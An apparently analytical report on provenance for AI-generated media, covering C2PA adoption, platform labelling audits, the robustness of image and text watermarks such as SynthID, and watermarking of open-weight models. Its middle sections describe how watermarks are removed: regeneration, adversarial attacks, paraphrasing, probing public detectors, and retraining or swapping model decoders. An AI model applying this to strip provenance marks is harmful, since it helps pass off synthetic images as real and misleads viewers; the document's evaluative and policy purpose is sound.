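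Someone checking a file also has to know where to look. Companies keep separate manifest stores, and Young and colleagues call for research on whether to join them. Watermark detectors are also separate. IPTC, which sets metadata standards for the news industry, notes that fact-checkers must currently upload a picture to each AI provider's checker in turn. Signatories of the EU Code have until 2 February 2027 to improve this, either by routing queries between detectors or by adding a public signpost that shows which detector to use.

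### Where C2PA is in use

C2PA has broad formal support. Google, OpenAI, Meta and Amazon joined its steering committee in 2024, and TikTok followed in July 2026. In February 2026 C2PA counted more than 6,000 members and affiliates with live applications of Content Credentials. That figure doesn't show how many pictures carry a manifest, or how many still have one when they reach a viewer.

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) examined files from ten popular AI tools on 21 September 2026. Six tools supplied C2PA credentials that a public checker could verify: Adobe, CapCut, Gemini, Grok, OpenAI and Runway. Meta AI, Kling AI and HappyHorse used other metadata without a verifiable credential, and Luma added only a visible mark. Meta AI's lack of a verifiable credential is surprising, given that Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee.

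Imperceptible watermarks have spread quickly. *AI Watermarking* (2026) could identify only Google, Meta and Amazon as users of them in September 2025, though the test that month also found Google's SynthID in Runway's output. By July 2026, Google was working with Apple, ElevenLabs, Kakao, NVIDIA and OpenAI on the use of SynthID, according to *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026).

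**Editing software.** Adobe helped found C2PA, and CapCut, ByteDance's video editor, also signs its AI output. The September test covered what these companies' AI features generate, but not whether their editors keep a manifest that a file already has, which is what matters when someone opens the flood picture to adjust the colours.

**Cameras and phones.** Young and colleagues list Google's Pixel 10 phone and recent cameras from Nikon, Leica and Canon among the devices that support C2PA. Cult of Mac reports that Apple Reference Image, a feature for proving that a photograph is real, apparently does not use C2PA and would not be available until a future version of iOS 27. A conventional camera signs pictures offline, where an attacker may be able to tamper with its software. According to the Microsoft study, high confidence is therefore impossible unless the signing happens in secure hardware.

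TikTok was the first social platform to support Content Credentials, according to Adobe (2024). It has since labelled more than 3 billion items as AI-generated, according to C2PA (2026), though that total also includes labels based on watermarks and creators' declarations. YouTube has used C2PA since October 2024 for a "captured with a camera" notice, described in PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024). For AI content, YouTube promises a disclosure based on credentials only when they indicate that the entire video is AI-made, so a real video with one synthetic scene would not qualify.

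X joined C2PA in 2021, when it was still Twitter, and left after Elon Musk bought it. It names no method for detecting AI content, but it labelled seven of the 17 files in the September test.

### What platforms kept and what they showed

Four audits have tested platforms by uploading AI content and recording what happened.

| Audit | Uploads | Labelled as AI |
|---|---|---|
| The Washington Post, October 2025 | One Sora video on eight platforms | One platform (YouTube) |
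| Indicator, October 2025 | 516 posts on five platforms | 169 posts (33%) |
| Indicator, 2026 | More than 200 files on five platforms | From 14% on Instagram to 67% on LinkedIn and Pinterest |
| Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 | 17 files on four platforms, 59 uploads in all | 36 uploads (61%) |

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025) is the most direct test of whether the credentials survive uploading. The newspaper generated a video with Sora, OpenAI's video app, and confirmed that the file's credentials identified it as AI-generated. It then posted the video to eight platforms using their default settings. All eight removed the credentials, and none gave users another way to see them. Only YouTube added a notice. It called the video "altered or synthetic content," and viewers had to open the description to see it.

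Indicator, a publication that covers digital deception, tested labelling on a larger scale. In its first audit, it found that Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools. TikTok labelled videos from its in-app tool but no other AI videos. Pinterest did best on images but labelled only 55% of them.

All the platforms except Instagram had improved by the second audit. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, which used files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, found that YouTube labelled about half of the uploads, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105. The results depended partly on how the author had made the file and which device he uploaded it from, so two people posting similar AI pictures could get different outcomes.

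In the most recent test, in September, Rijsbosch and colleagues asked each tool for a realistic picture and a realistic video of a person walking down a street, though some tools could produce only one of the two. They posted the files publicly and checked for labels after 24 hours. Instagram labelled 14 of 17 files, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8. Some of the labels on Instagram and YouTube appear only in the post's description, one or two clicks away.

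The results for individual tools suggest that C2PA credentials help. Platforms labelled 28 of the 38 uploads (74%) from the six tools that supplied verifiable credentials, and 8 of the 21 (38%) from the other four. Instagram labelled all 11 files it received from the six tools. TikTok, which names C2PA as one of its detection methods, missed four of the same 11, including both from OpenAI. YouTube labelled a Luma video that had no machine-readable signal, possibly because it had introduced its own detection system in May.

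Instagram did strikingly better than in Indicator's second audit. The choice of tools doesn't explain the improvement, because Instagram labelled all five of the September files from Meta, Google and OpenAI. But five files from one account are too few to show that Instagram has fixed the problem.

The researchers also downloaded their posts, where the platforms allowed it, and examined the files again. Most of the original signals were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's checkers could read. The surviving signals were almost certainly SynthID, because both checkers can detect it and the platforms had removed most of the metadata. This supports the laboratory results, but only a few of the files carried SynthID, the paper does not report how many still had it after downloading, and OpenAI's checker does not support video.

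TikTok consistently wrote its own AI label into downloaded files, both in ordinary metadata and as a C2PA credential. YouTube did so in some cases. This shows that a large platform can attach signed credentials after re-encoding a file.

Platforms label AI content less often when it is already in circulation. The same researchers collected posts in late August with keywords such as "flood", "war" and "trump", and examined 400 of them by hand. They found 43 deepfakes, and only 14 (33%) had a platform label. A post can lack a label because its creator removed the signals, because an earlier platform did, or because the tool never added any. The study can't separate these causes, but each would pull the rate below the 61% for files that came straight from a generator.

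### Why platforms discard metadata

One reason is that platforms built their image processing before C2PA existed. *The Birthmark Standard* (2026), a paper on authenticating photographs, cites a 2021 account by Twitter's engineers of a compression system that removes EXIF data, which records the camera's settings and often the time and place. C2PA released its first full specification in January 2022. A system designed to keep only the picture would have removed C2PA manifests too, without anyone deciding to remove them.

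File size is another reason, since a platform sends each picture to viewers many times. A manifest can include thumbnails of earlier versions of the picture, which take up a lot of space compared with a small preview image.

Privacy is the best argument for stripping metadata. A photograph's metadata can reveal where someone lives, and most people who post pictures never check it. Deleting all of it is simple and safe. A platform that wants to keep provenance data has to sort harmless fields from sensitive ones, and it can't edit a signed manifest without breaking the signature. IPTC quotes the EU Code's advice to put sensitive information in a place "separate from the AI transparency metadata", so that a platform could delete one and keep the other.

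These reasons better explain why stripping began than why it continues. TikTok has shown that a platform can sign files again after processing them. LinkedIn automatically displayed the credential on a test picture that Young and colleagues posted in February 2026. Brendan Quinn, IPTC's managing director, told Indicator that platforms "have the talent to implement C2PA tomorrow" and lack only the will. Rijsbosch and colleagues cite research in which engagement fell when content carried an AI label, so platforms may also have a commercial reason to hesitate.

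Some platforms read the data without passing it on. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped develop C2PA, told Indicator in 2025 that platforms sometimes use credentials internally and don't display them. The manifest is intact when the file arrives, so a platform can read it, decide on a label, and then discard it when making the smaller copies.

### What a duty to preserve would change

Suppose one user posts the flood picture on a platform, and another downloads it and posts it on a second platform. At present, the first platform may label the picture, but the downloaded copy will probably have no manifest. The second platform can then label it only if it can detect the watermark or has its own detection system. If the first platform had to preserve the provenance data, as California will require from January 2027, the second could read it and label the picture too.

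To do this, the first platform could sign a new manifest for the compressed picture that refers to the original. It could also keep the original manifest on its servers and let users inspect it there. This is simpler but doesn't help with copies that people download and post elsewhere.

Requiring platforms to read and display the data would have a more immediate effect. If the four platforms in the September test had labelled every upload from the six tools with verifiable credentials, the total would have risen from 36 to 46 of 59, or 78%. Most of the remaining gap comes from tools that did not use C2PA, and a rule on platforms can't fix that.

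Young and colleagues warn that California's "widely adopted" specifications could include EXIF and IPTC fields, which anyone can edit, as well as signed C2PA manifests. Someone could change the date on a photograph of an old flood, and a platform that displayed all the metadata it found would show viewers the false date. The study therefore advises platforms to distinguish secure provenance data from insecure data. California's separate labelling duty applies only to data that "reliably" indicate AI content, but its duty to let users inspect provenance data has no such limit.

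The EU has no equivalent duty. Its Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, such as threats to elections, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one possible measure. Election guidelines issued in 2024 add that labels should stay attached when users reshare content. Rijsbosch and colleagues note that the Act leaves the choice of measures to the platforms. An EU regulator could therefore criticise a platform for handling deepfakes badly, but would struggle to argue that discarding a manifest was a breach in itself.

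## Can a watermark withstand deliberate removal?

Nobody has yet demonstrated a watermark that withstands every known attack. Between 2023 and 2026, researchers removed most of the image watermarks they targeted, including Google's SynthID, often while keeping the pictures usable. Some newer watermarks survive attacks that defeated older ones, and removing a watermark can still take time or degrade the picture. Text watermarks are weaker because a thorough rewrite removes them.

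### Detection as a statistical test

Suppose a company hides the same string of 48 bits (ones and zeros) in every picture its model generates. To rule out coincidence, the detector reads 48 bits from a picture and counts how many match the company's string. An undamaged marked picture matches all 48. An unmarked picture should match about 24, because each bit has an even chance of matching.

The company must choose how many matches count as a detection. If it requires 41, an unmarked picture passes as often as 48 coin tosses give at least 41 heads:

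P = [C(48,41) + C(48,42) + … + C(48,48)] ÷ 2⁴⁸ ≈ 0.0000003

Here C(48,41) is the number of ways to choose 41 tosses out of 48. The result is about 3 in 10 million. A remover can defeat this detector by corrupting only 8 of the 48 bits. The other 40 still match, which would happen by luck less than twice in a million tries, but 40 is below the threshold, so the detector reports nothing.

A lower threshold makes removal harder but exposes more photographers to false accusations. If the company requires only 33 matches, the remover has to corrupt 16 bits, but about 0.7% of unmarked pictures pass as marked. *Google SynthID Detector Verifies OpenAI and Nvidia Content* (Voss, 2026) reports that Google's detector handles more than a million requests a day. A million unmarked pictures a day would produce about 6,600 false alarms a day at the lower threshold, which is too many for a public checker,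 compared with one every three days at the higher threshold.

According to *SynthID-Image*, the bits a real detector reads from unmarked pictures usually don't behave like fair coin tosses, so the formula can give the wrong false-alarm rate. Google DeepMind prefers to compare a picture's score with the scores of a large set of pictures it already knows to be marked or unmarked.

### The main kinds of attack

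*DeMark* (2026), a paper on removing watermarks, sorts attacks into three classes: distortion, regeneration and adversarial attacks.

**Distortion** means ordinary editing, such as compression, blurring or added noise, which the better watermarks usually survive.

**Regeneration** means having another AI model redraw the picture. The new version shows the same scene, but the second model has produced all the pixels. That model has learned what pictures look like, and nothing in that training leads it to reproduce a faint watermark that doesn't contribute to the scene.

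**Adversarial attacks** use optimisation to search for small changes that make a detector fail. The attacker can test the changes against the real detector, an imitation of it, or a general measure of how much the hidden pattern has changed.

An attacker who can download and alter the generating model may not need any of these, because they may be able to switch off the watermark before generating the picture.

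Adding a second watermark can also erase the first. *Watermarks Attack Watermarks* (2026) found that this is a general removal method that needs few resources, and that whoever marks the picture last can plausibly claim to have made it. A company that follows the marking rules when its tool alters a picture could therefore accidentally erase another company's watermark. The picture would still be marked as AI, but the mark would identify the wrong generator.

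### The case that strong watermarks are impossible

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, distinguish strong watermarks from weak ones. A strong watermark is one that an attacker with limited computing power cannot remove without seriously damaging the content. A weak watermark only has to resist a specified set of changes. They prove that strong watermarks are impossible if two assumptions hold:

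- The attacker can judge quality, meaning that they can tell whether an altered output is still as good a response to the original prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that preserve quality reasonably often, and enough of these changes can lead from one good output to almost any other.

The flood picture from earlier sections can illustrate the proof. There are a huge number of good pictures of a flooded high street, but only a small fraction of them can trigger the detector, because otherwise it would often flag pictures that the company's model did not make. The attacker starts with a marked picture and repeatedly makes small random changes, keeping each one only if the new version is at least as good. After enough rounds, the picture is close to a random choice from all the good flood pictures, so it almost certainly won't trigger the detector.

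The attacker doesn't need to have the secret key or even know which watermarking scheme was used. They can also use much weaker models than the one that generated the picture, since judging an output is usually easier than producing it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on text from Llama 2, an open-weight language model, using three watermarking schemes. The attack reduced average detection scores from between 3.5 and 8.2 standard deviations above chance to between 0.7 and 1.6, too low to count as a detection even at a 5% false-alarm rate. GPT-4 then compared the two versions on a scale from −1 (strong preference for the original) to +1 (strong preference for the altered text). The averages were between −0.07 and −0.09, a very small loss of quality, though they cover only texts on which the attack succeeded.

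The assumptions may fail in practice. Small changes might not lead from one good output to another without lowering quality along the way, or might take too long to be worthwhile. The attacker may also judge quality poorly. In 2023 Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that people could ask a general model to grade text but not yet pictures or sound. That objection is weaker now that chatbots such as Gemini accept images.

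More importantly, the proof guarantees that the attack preserves an image's quality, but not its content. The attacker ends up with a good picture of a flood, but it may show a different street. This is a problem only for an attacker who needs a particular image rather than any convincing picture of a flood. The proof also doesn't rule out weak watermarks, so a law can still require a mark to survive a list of named attacks. Experiments have to show how long that list can be.

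### Early removal experiments

In *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI* (2023), Zhao, Zhang and colleagues showed that regeneration worked against all four pixel-level watermarks they tested, with lower detection rates and better image quality than earlier attacks. They suggested that semantic watermarks might resist it. These alter the broader structure of the picture, such as its shapes and layout, so a model that redraws the picture may copy the mark too.

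A competition at NeurIPS 2024, "Erasing the Invisible", tested whether watermarks could withstand deliberate removal. Entrants received 300 watermarked pictures in each of two tracks. In one track they knew which watermarking methods the organisers had used but not the settings, and in the other they knew neither. The organisers scored each entry on how many pictures a detector still recognised as watermarked, at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, and on how much the pictures had deteriorated.

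*First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (Shamshad, Bakr and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning team left only 3.7% of the marks detectable in the first track and 4.3% in the second. The first track used variants of two semantic watermarks, Tree-Ring and StegaStamp. StegaStamp can survive being printed and photographed, but this did not protect it from an attack designed for it.

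Removing the watermarks measurably reduced image quality. An early version of the winning method left 2.3% of watermarks detectable in the first track but spoiled the colour and contrast. Repairing the images cut the quality penalty from 0.192 to 0.153, but the detection rate rose to 3.7%. The contest was also easier for attackers than some real situations, because teams could submit up to five times a day and see their scores.

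UnMarker, published in 2025, is designed to remove any image watermark without access to a detector. *Sequential Semantic-Non-Semantic Watermarking* (2026) describes it as a combination of two attacks. The first disturbs fine detail, where pixel-level watermarks are usually hidden. The second makes smoother changes across neighbouring pixels to disrupt semantic watermarks.

Later tests of UnMarker disagree about how well it works. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) compared it with FLUX and GPT-4o, general image models not built to remove watermarks. When each attack included a 10% crop, a detector still found the Tree-Ring watermark in 18% of pictures after UnMarker and 56% after GPT-4o. Without the crop, GPT-4o did better than UnMarker's gentler version. *DeMark* reports that UnMarker noticeably reduces image quality and takes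 up to five minutes per picture. Another team measured more than 700 seconds on a powerful data-centre chip.

### SynthID and the attacks of 2026

In *MarkNull*, Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a new attack against nine watermarking schemes, with 100 pictures for each. They assume that the attacker has no detector and doesn't know which watermark the picture contains. They also tested their attack and several older ones on 20 watermarked pictures from Imagen 3, a Google image model, and asked Gemini whether each still had its SynthID watermark.

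| Attack | Bits still correct, average of eight schemes | SynthID pictures that Gemini missed | Quality of those 20 pictures (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest regeneration | 80% | 0% | 4.07 |
| Regeneration with a diffusion model | 79% | 100% | 3.66 |
| Redrawing as the next frame of a video | 58% | 100% | 1.21 |
| UnMarker | 92% | 100% | 2.86 |
| MarkNull | 53% | 100% | 3.87 |
| MarkNull, fast version | 57% | 100% | 3.70 |

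The second column shows the share of bits that still match, so 50% means that nothing useful is left. The ninth scheme, Tree-Ring, has no bits to read. Cao and colleagues count simple regeneration as a failed attack, since 80% of the bits still matched. But in the 48-bit example, 80% is about 38 matches, which passes a threshold of 33 but not one of 41. Whether the attack works therefore depends on how many false alarms the company will accept.

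MarkNull is not a universal remover either. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the detector still found Tree-Ring in 43% of pictures.

The SynthID result rests on a small sample, and 20 successes out of 20 are compatible with a true success rate as low as 86%. Gemini can also give inconsistent answers. When The Intercept (2026) asked it repeatedly about one doctored photograph in January 2026, it first detected signs of Google's AI and later reported that Google's AI had not made the image. Random mistakes are unlikely to explain the results in the table, though, because Gemini recognised all 20 pictures after the simplest regeneration attack and none after the others.

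This pattern fits Google DeepMind's own account of its design. *SynthID-Image* states that the developers tested the watermark against weak regeneration models and made sure it survived them. Against stronger attacks, they aimed only to make removal "computationally infeasible at scale" for someone without inside access. The fast version of MarkNull takes half a second per picture on one data-centre chip, or 7,200 pictures an hour. If the result holds in a larger test, SynthID has missed that goal, at least for the version of the watermark in the pictures tested.

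*Disentangle and Drop* (2026) supports the general finding with attack software that learned to separate a picture's content from its hidden mark. The same settings worked on seven families of watermark. The paper concludes that withstanding compression, resizing and blurring is little evidence that a watermark will withstand this kind of attack.

Automatic scores may also misrepresent quality. *SynthID-Image* argues that they cannot replace human judges, and few of the attack results rest on human ratings. But an attacker may not care about small flaws. Someone passing off the flood picture as news needs it to look convincing on a phone, where slight blurring would probably go unnoticed.

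### Newer defences

Some watermarks withstand these attacks better than others. *SERUM* (2026) describes a watermark for diffusion models, which generate a picture by refining random noise in steps. At a 1% false-alarm rate, its detector found more than 99% of marks after four removal attacks, including an advanced form of regeneration. It found about 90% after two stronger attacks and 58% after the most destructive one. The developers had not trained the detector on any of these attacks.

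Although *Hide&Seek* (2026) presents an attack of its own, it also found that semantic watermarks held up very well against advanced attacks. It tested StegaStamp and Tree-Ring, the two designs that the NeurIPS winners defeated. The winners built a separate attack for each design, so a watermark that resists general attacks may still fail against someone who knows which watermark to expect.

Another approach is to prove a limit on what an attacker can achieve. In *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access*, Lee and Chang (2026) hide the mark in a diffusion model's starting noise. The detector checks a picture by working backwards to estimate that noise. An attacker who knows the detector's boundary between marked and unmarked pictures can push a picture across it with a very small change. Lee and Chang hide that boundary with a secret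 transformation, part of which is new for every picture.

A planned attack on the watermark can provably do essentially no better than adding random noise √2 (about 1.4) times as strong. In an experiment on 100 pictures, a targeted attack at the highest strength tested removed 8% of the simplest marks, the same share as random noise. The watermark also survived regeneration at three strengths.

This doesn't contradict the impossibility proof. Lee and Chang limit how much the attacker may change the original picture, while Zhang and colleagues let the attacker produce any picture of equal quality. By Zhang and colleagues' definition, the new scheme is a weak watermark, though an unusually good one. Lee and Chang did not test it against MarkNull. It also missed about 7% of marks after heavy JPEG compression in the smaller of two models, so a scheme that resists attackers better is not necessarily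 the best at surviving accidental damage.

A company can also look for signs of tampering. Cao and colleagues built a detector for pictures altered by MarkNull and report promising results. A company that could no longer find the watermark but could tell that the picture had been tampered with could still meet the EU Code's measure of success against attacks, though it would have to keep up with each new removal method.

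### What rewriting does to text watermarks

An image has millions of pixels in which to hide a watermark, but text has only the choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) explains Claude's method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing from a list of likely next words. After "The weather today was cold and", it might choose "overcast" or "grey", and normally a random number determines which. With the watermark on, a secret key and the few preceding words determine the choice instead. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether they follow the pattern it sets.

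The watermark's signal builds up over many choices of word or symbol, so short passages carry little of it. Factual statements and computer code also carry less, because often only one choice is correct.

The effect of editing is easiest to see in a simpler scheme, where the key marks half the vocabulary as "favoured" at each step and the model chooses favoured tokens more often. In a passage of 200 tokens, the length above which the EU Code calls for a text watermark, unmarked text should contain about 100 favoured tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that the average score for one such scheme fell from 6.2 standard deviations before their attack to 1.6 after it. In a 200-token passage, that corresponds to a drop from 144 favoured tokens to about 112.

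Correcting a few words in such a passage would leave most of the surplus in place. If the detector scored each word separately, an editor would have to replace about three-quarters of the words to bring 144 down to 112. In practice fewer changes are enough, because each word's score also depends on the words before it, so replacing one word affects the scores of those that follow.

Another AI model can make changes on that scale in seconds by paraphrasing the text. *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (Goedecke, 2026) argues that even a fairly weak model without a watermark is good enough. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka agrees that moderate to heavy rephrasing would remove Claude's mark, but expects it to make the text worse, because the editor doesn't know which words carry the mark and has to change many. Anthropic says that light editing probably won't remove the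 mark completely but that a complete rewrite will. An editorial in *Nature*, quoted by the journalism magazine CJR, called removing SynthID-Text's watermark "comparatively easy for a determined individual".

The experimental evidence is more mixed than these opinions. Zhang and colleagues noted in 2023 that paraphrases in earlier studies often left some of the original wording intact or lowered the quality of the text. Language models have improved greatly since then, so they should now be able to replace more of the wording with less loss of quality. A published test of paraphrasing on the watermarks that companies introduced in 2026 would show how much of the signal survives.

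Translation can also remove a watermark legally. If someone asks Claude for an article in English and uses another company's tool to translate it into French, the second tool replaces every word. Translations don't have to be marked, and the Code protects only existing metadata, so the French article could have no watermark even if both companies follow the rules.

### Public detectors help removers too

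A watermark is of little use to the public if only its maker can read it. In November 2025, Google began letting all Gemini users check images for SynthID watermarks, as Kohli and Richardson (2025) announced in *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*. According to Voss, the separate SynthID Detector opened worldwide on 7 October 2026 and covers media from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Anthropic has promised a detection service that other software can query. The EU Code asks companies to make detection available.

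Public access to a watermark checker helps removers in two ways, the simpler of which is trial and error. Goedecke points out that someone with a free checker can keep changing a text until it no longer detects the watermark. This takes only a few queries, so a daily limit on each account would hardly slow down a person with one picture or essay to disguise.

The other danger is that an attacker learns the secret behind the watermark. Lee and Chang showed that enough detector answers could reveal the hidden transformation in an earlier defence, which would make every picture using it easy to attack. For the smaller model they studied, the attacker would need on the order of 16,384² queries, or about 270 million. Limits on use are much more effective against this attack, although an attacker could spread the queries over many accounts. Lee and Chang's new scheme resists queries prepared in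 advance, but they do not claim the same protection against an attacker who uses each answer to choose the next query.

An attacker may also be able to build an imitation of the detector. Weatherbed's *Has Google's AI watermarking system been reverse-engineered?* describes a software developer's claim to have built one for SynthID. Google denies the claim, but Lee and Chang treat the developer's program as an approximation of the real detector. Nobody can limit how many times a day an attacker runs such a program on their own computer.

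Goedecke thinks the law's call for "interoperable" marks makes matters worse, because companies might have to publish how their watermarks work. But the Code's options for linking detectors don't require companies to release the detectors. This matters because *SynthID-Image* warns that removal becomes "particularly easy" when attackers can download the encoder or detector and study it.

However, keeping detectors secret would not have stopped the most effective attacks on images, MarkNull and UnMarker, because they don't need one. Closing the public checkers would make trial and error harder, but it would also stop journalists and ordinary viewers from reading the marks. For images, a hosted checker with limits on use seems worth the risk. The case is weaker for text, because a few rounds of paraphrasing and checking may be enough to remove the mark, and the detectors miss many unedited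 passages anyway.

### What "technically feasible" can mean

Neither the EU's rules nor California's can sensibly require a watermark that nobody can remove. California's standard, "extraordinarily difficult to remove", is hard to meet even for images. Building a tool like MarkNull takes expertise, but the finished tool can remove a mark in half a second. California's law therefore depends heavily on its feasibility qualifier.

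The experiments do support a minimum standard that watermarks survive ordinary edits and simple regeneration. SynthID has survived both in tests and is in commercial use on a huge scale, so a large image company whose watermark fails against either would struggle to argue that nothing better was available.

It is less clear whether companies must match the best laboratory results. *SERUM* did well against attacks similar to some that defeated SynthID, but it works only with diffusion models and has to be part of the generation process. Google DeepMind chose to add SynthID after generation so that one watermark and one detector could serve all its present and future models. It also expects to run the detector far more often than it adds marks, so slow detection would be expensive. Cost is a factor under the AI Act, and a single paper probably doesn't establish a "generally acknowledged" state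 of the art. A regulator could still ask a company to test the newer methods and explain why it hasn't adopted them.

Any such comparison needs a fixed false-alarm rate. *SERUM* reports results at a rate of 1%, the NeurIPS contest used 0.1%, and the 48-bit detector uses 3 in 10 million. A company could make a fragile watermark look robust by choosing a lenient threshold for the test and a stricter one for its public checker. The test should also specify how much damage removal must do to the picture for the defence to count as successful, since an attacker can remove any watermark by ruining the image.

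Companies can't upgrade the marks on pictures already in circulation. Google's tools had made more than 100 billion images and videos by the spring of 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID watermark is hard to break* (2026). A better encoder helps only new content, though a better detector may recover some damaged marks. The fairest way to judge a watermark would therefore be by the methods available when the company generated the picture, even though attackers can use newer ones.

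## Can obligations reach open-weight models?

Obligations can reach companies that build apps on open-weight models and sites that distribute the models, but they have little effect on copies people have already downloaded. Someone who runs a model on their own computer controls every step that could add a mark. Researchers have tried building watermarks into the model itself, but most of those tested so far either fade when someone retrains the model or appear only in response to a secret prompt.

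### How open image models spread

Many open image generators descend from a few base models, such as Stability AI's Stable Diffusion and Black Forest Labs' FLUX. Adapting a base model costs far less than training one. Fine-tuning continues the training on a small set of new pictures, for example to teach the model a drawing style. A popular method called LoRA keeps the original weights and stores the changes in a small add-on file called an adapter.

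People share base models, fine-tunes and adapters on hosting sites such as Civitai, which specialises in image models, and Hugging Face, which carries AI models of every kind. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026) reports just over 3 million public models on Hugging Face in September 2026, along with nearly 1.5 million Spaces, which are apps and demos that run on the site.

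A user might make the flood picture this way by downloading a base model from Hugging Face and an adapter from Civitai, then loading both into a local interface such as ComfyUI, a free program for running image models. The two model developers, the two hosts and the makers of the interface each supply something, but none of them handles the picture.

### Where a watermark can sit

Stable Diffusion has two main parts. The generator turns random noise into a compressed description of a picture, and the decoder turns that description into pixels. A developer can put a watermark in the code around these parts, in a separate module, or in the weights of either part.

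| Place | How the mark gets into the picture | What someone running the model can do |
|---|---|---|
| Surrounding code | A program marks the finished picture, or plants a pattern in the starting noise | Skip the step |
| Separate module | An extra network or adapter adds the mark | Leave the module out |
| Decoder weights | The decoder turns any description into marked pixels | Retrain the decoder, or swap in an unmarked one |
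| Generator weights | The generator produces descriptions that lead to marked pictures | Retrain the generator |

Stable Diffusion's optional watermark comes from the code around the model, which calls an open-source library to mark each finished picture. Rebuffi, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models*, point out that a user can bypass this kind of watermark by removing a single line of code. Anyone can also use the library, which includes the program that reads the mark, to check whether a picture still has the mark or to add it to a genuine photograph.

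Watermark patterns in the starting noise are no safer, because whoever runs the model also chooses the noise. This rules out Lee and Chang's scheme for open models, even though it resisted deliberate attacks on finished images unusually well.

Signed metadata has a similar weakness. A program that signs manifests on the user's computer needs the private key there, so the user could copy the key and sign anything with it.

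A watermark built into a model's weights doesn't depend on a separate step that users can skip, so they have to change the model to remove it. *AngelFingerprint* (2026), for example, marks the output of Stable Diffusion 3 by changing only the values of the weights, which leaves the marked model with the same structure as any other fine-tune.

### Watermarks in the weights

Meta's *The Stable Signature* (2023) was an early attempt at this. It fine-tuned the decoder so that every picture contained the same hidden signature, which a matching program could read. It also reported that retraining the decoder to remove the signature badly damaged the pictures, and so described the mark as robust.

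About a year later, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) overturned that conclusion in *Stable Signature is Unstable*. They fine-tuned the decoder in a different way and removed the signature from Stable Diffusion 2.1 while keeping the pictures sharp. The decoder is about a tenth the size of the generator, so retraining it takes much less computing power.

Most attacks on finished pictures have to be repeated for each picture, but a single change to the decoder leaves every picture the model makes afterward unmarked. One skilled person can therefore make the change and share the altered model with people who could not have changed it themselves.

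Ordinary customisation can also damage a mark. Rebuffi and colleagues, most of them at Meta, trained a 64-bit watermark into the generator of a diffusion model. A detector read 99.5% of the bits correctly from unedited pictures, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers then fine-tuned the model with LoRA on 50 unmarked pictures of one subject, as a user might. After 2,500 training steps, the detector read about 82% of the bits correctly when the training was gentle and 70% when it was more aggressive. For a second model, which builds a picture piece by piece, the figures were 76% and 65%.

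The coin-toss calculation from the previous section converts these percentages into detections. A score of 82% is about 52 matches out of 64, which an unmarked picture would reach by luck about twice in 10 million tries. A score of 70% is about 45 matches, which would happen about once in 1,300 tries. A public checker that handles a million pictures a day would need a threshold near 52 matches to keep false alarms rare. It would then recognise roughly half of the pictures after gentle fine-tuning and very few after aggressive fine-tuning. Nobody in this scenario was trying to remove the watermark, so models can lose provenance signals unintentionally, as files can.

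Putting the mark in the decoder avoids this problem, because a LoRA adapter normally changes only the generator. But the user can then replace the decoder. Rebuffi and colleagues recommend marking the generator instead when an unmarked version of the decoder is already public. This is true of Stable Diffusion, whose early versions have been available without a built-in watermark since 2022.

The highest survival figures come from watermarks designed to show that someone copied a model, rather than to label every picture it makes. In *SleeperMark*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned marked copies of Stable Diffusion 1.4 on pictures in a cartoon style. An older in-weight watermark, AquaLoRA, became unreadable in fewer than 100 steps, while almost all of SleeperMark's bits were still correct after 1,600. However, SleeperMark appears only when the prompt contains a secret trigger. A developer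 can use the trigger to test a suspicious model, but an ordinary prompt for a flooded high street produces a picture with no mark.

Even for proving ownership, SleeperMark is fragile against someone who targets it. *Cert-LAS* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that random changes to the weights had to reach a size of 0.009 before detection noticeably dropped, but changes aimed at the watermark needed to be only 0.0003, 30 times smaller. The paper's own method has a mathematical guarantee as long as changes to the weights stay within a set limit. An investigator needs a copy of the suspect model to use it, so it can't help a viewer who has only a picture.

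*LoRA-Key* (2026) puts the mark in an adapter. On Realistic Vision and ChilloutMix, two popular fine-tunes of Stable Diffusion, its detector found 88% and 93% of the marks after attacks on the pictures. Both fine-tunes appear to be older than the watermark. If so, the test shows that the adapter works on a model someone has already altered, but not that the mark would survive further training. A user can also leave out an adapter that comes as a separate file.

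Results for text models are similar. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that its in-weight watermark was still detectable in 70% of passages after 300 fine-tuning steps and 37% after 1,500, at a 5% false-alarm rate. The best rival methods reached 48% and 23%. *OpenStamp* (2026) compared four text watermarks during fine-tuning on web text and found that all of them weakened, though its own held up best.

### How many image tools mark their output

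The best evidence on actual practice comes from Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025), *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content*, also known as *Missing the Mark*. They chose 50 widely used image systems from Google search results, Apple's App Store and Hugging Face. They made at least two pictures with each system, using a neutral prompt ("A PhD student") and a request for a deepfake of Donald Trump in a McDonald's. If a system refused the second prompt, they asked for a fake photograph of the river Maas flooding Maastricht. They then inspected the metadata, ran the publicly available watermark detectors, and searched each system's documentation and any published code for signs of marking.

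| Kind of system | Tested | Marked at least some pictures |
|---|---|---|
| A company's own model in its own app | 10 | 8 |
| An app that uses other companies' models through an online connection | 15 | 6 |
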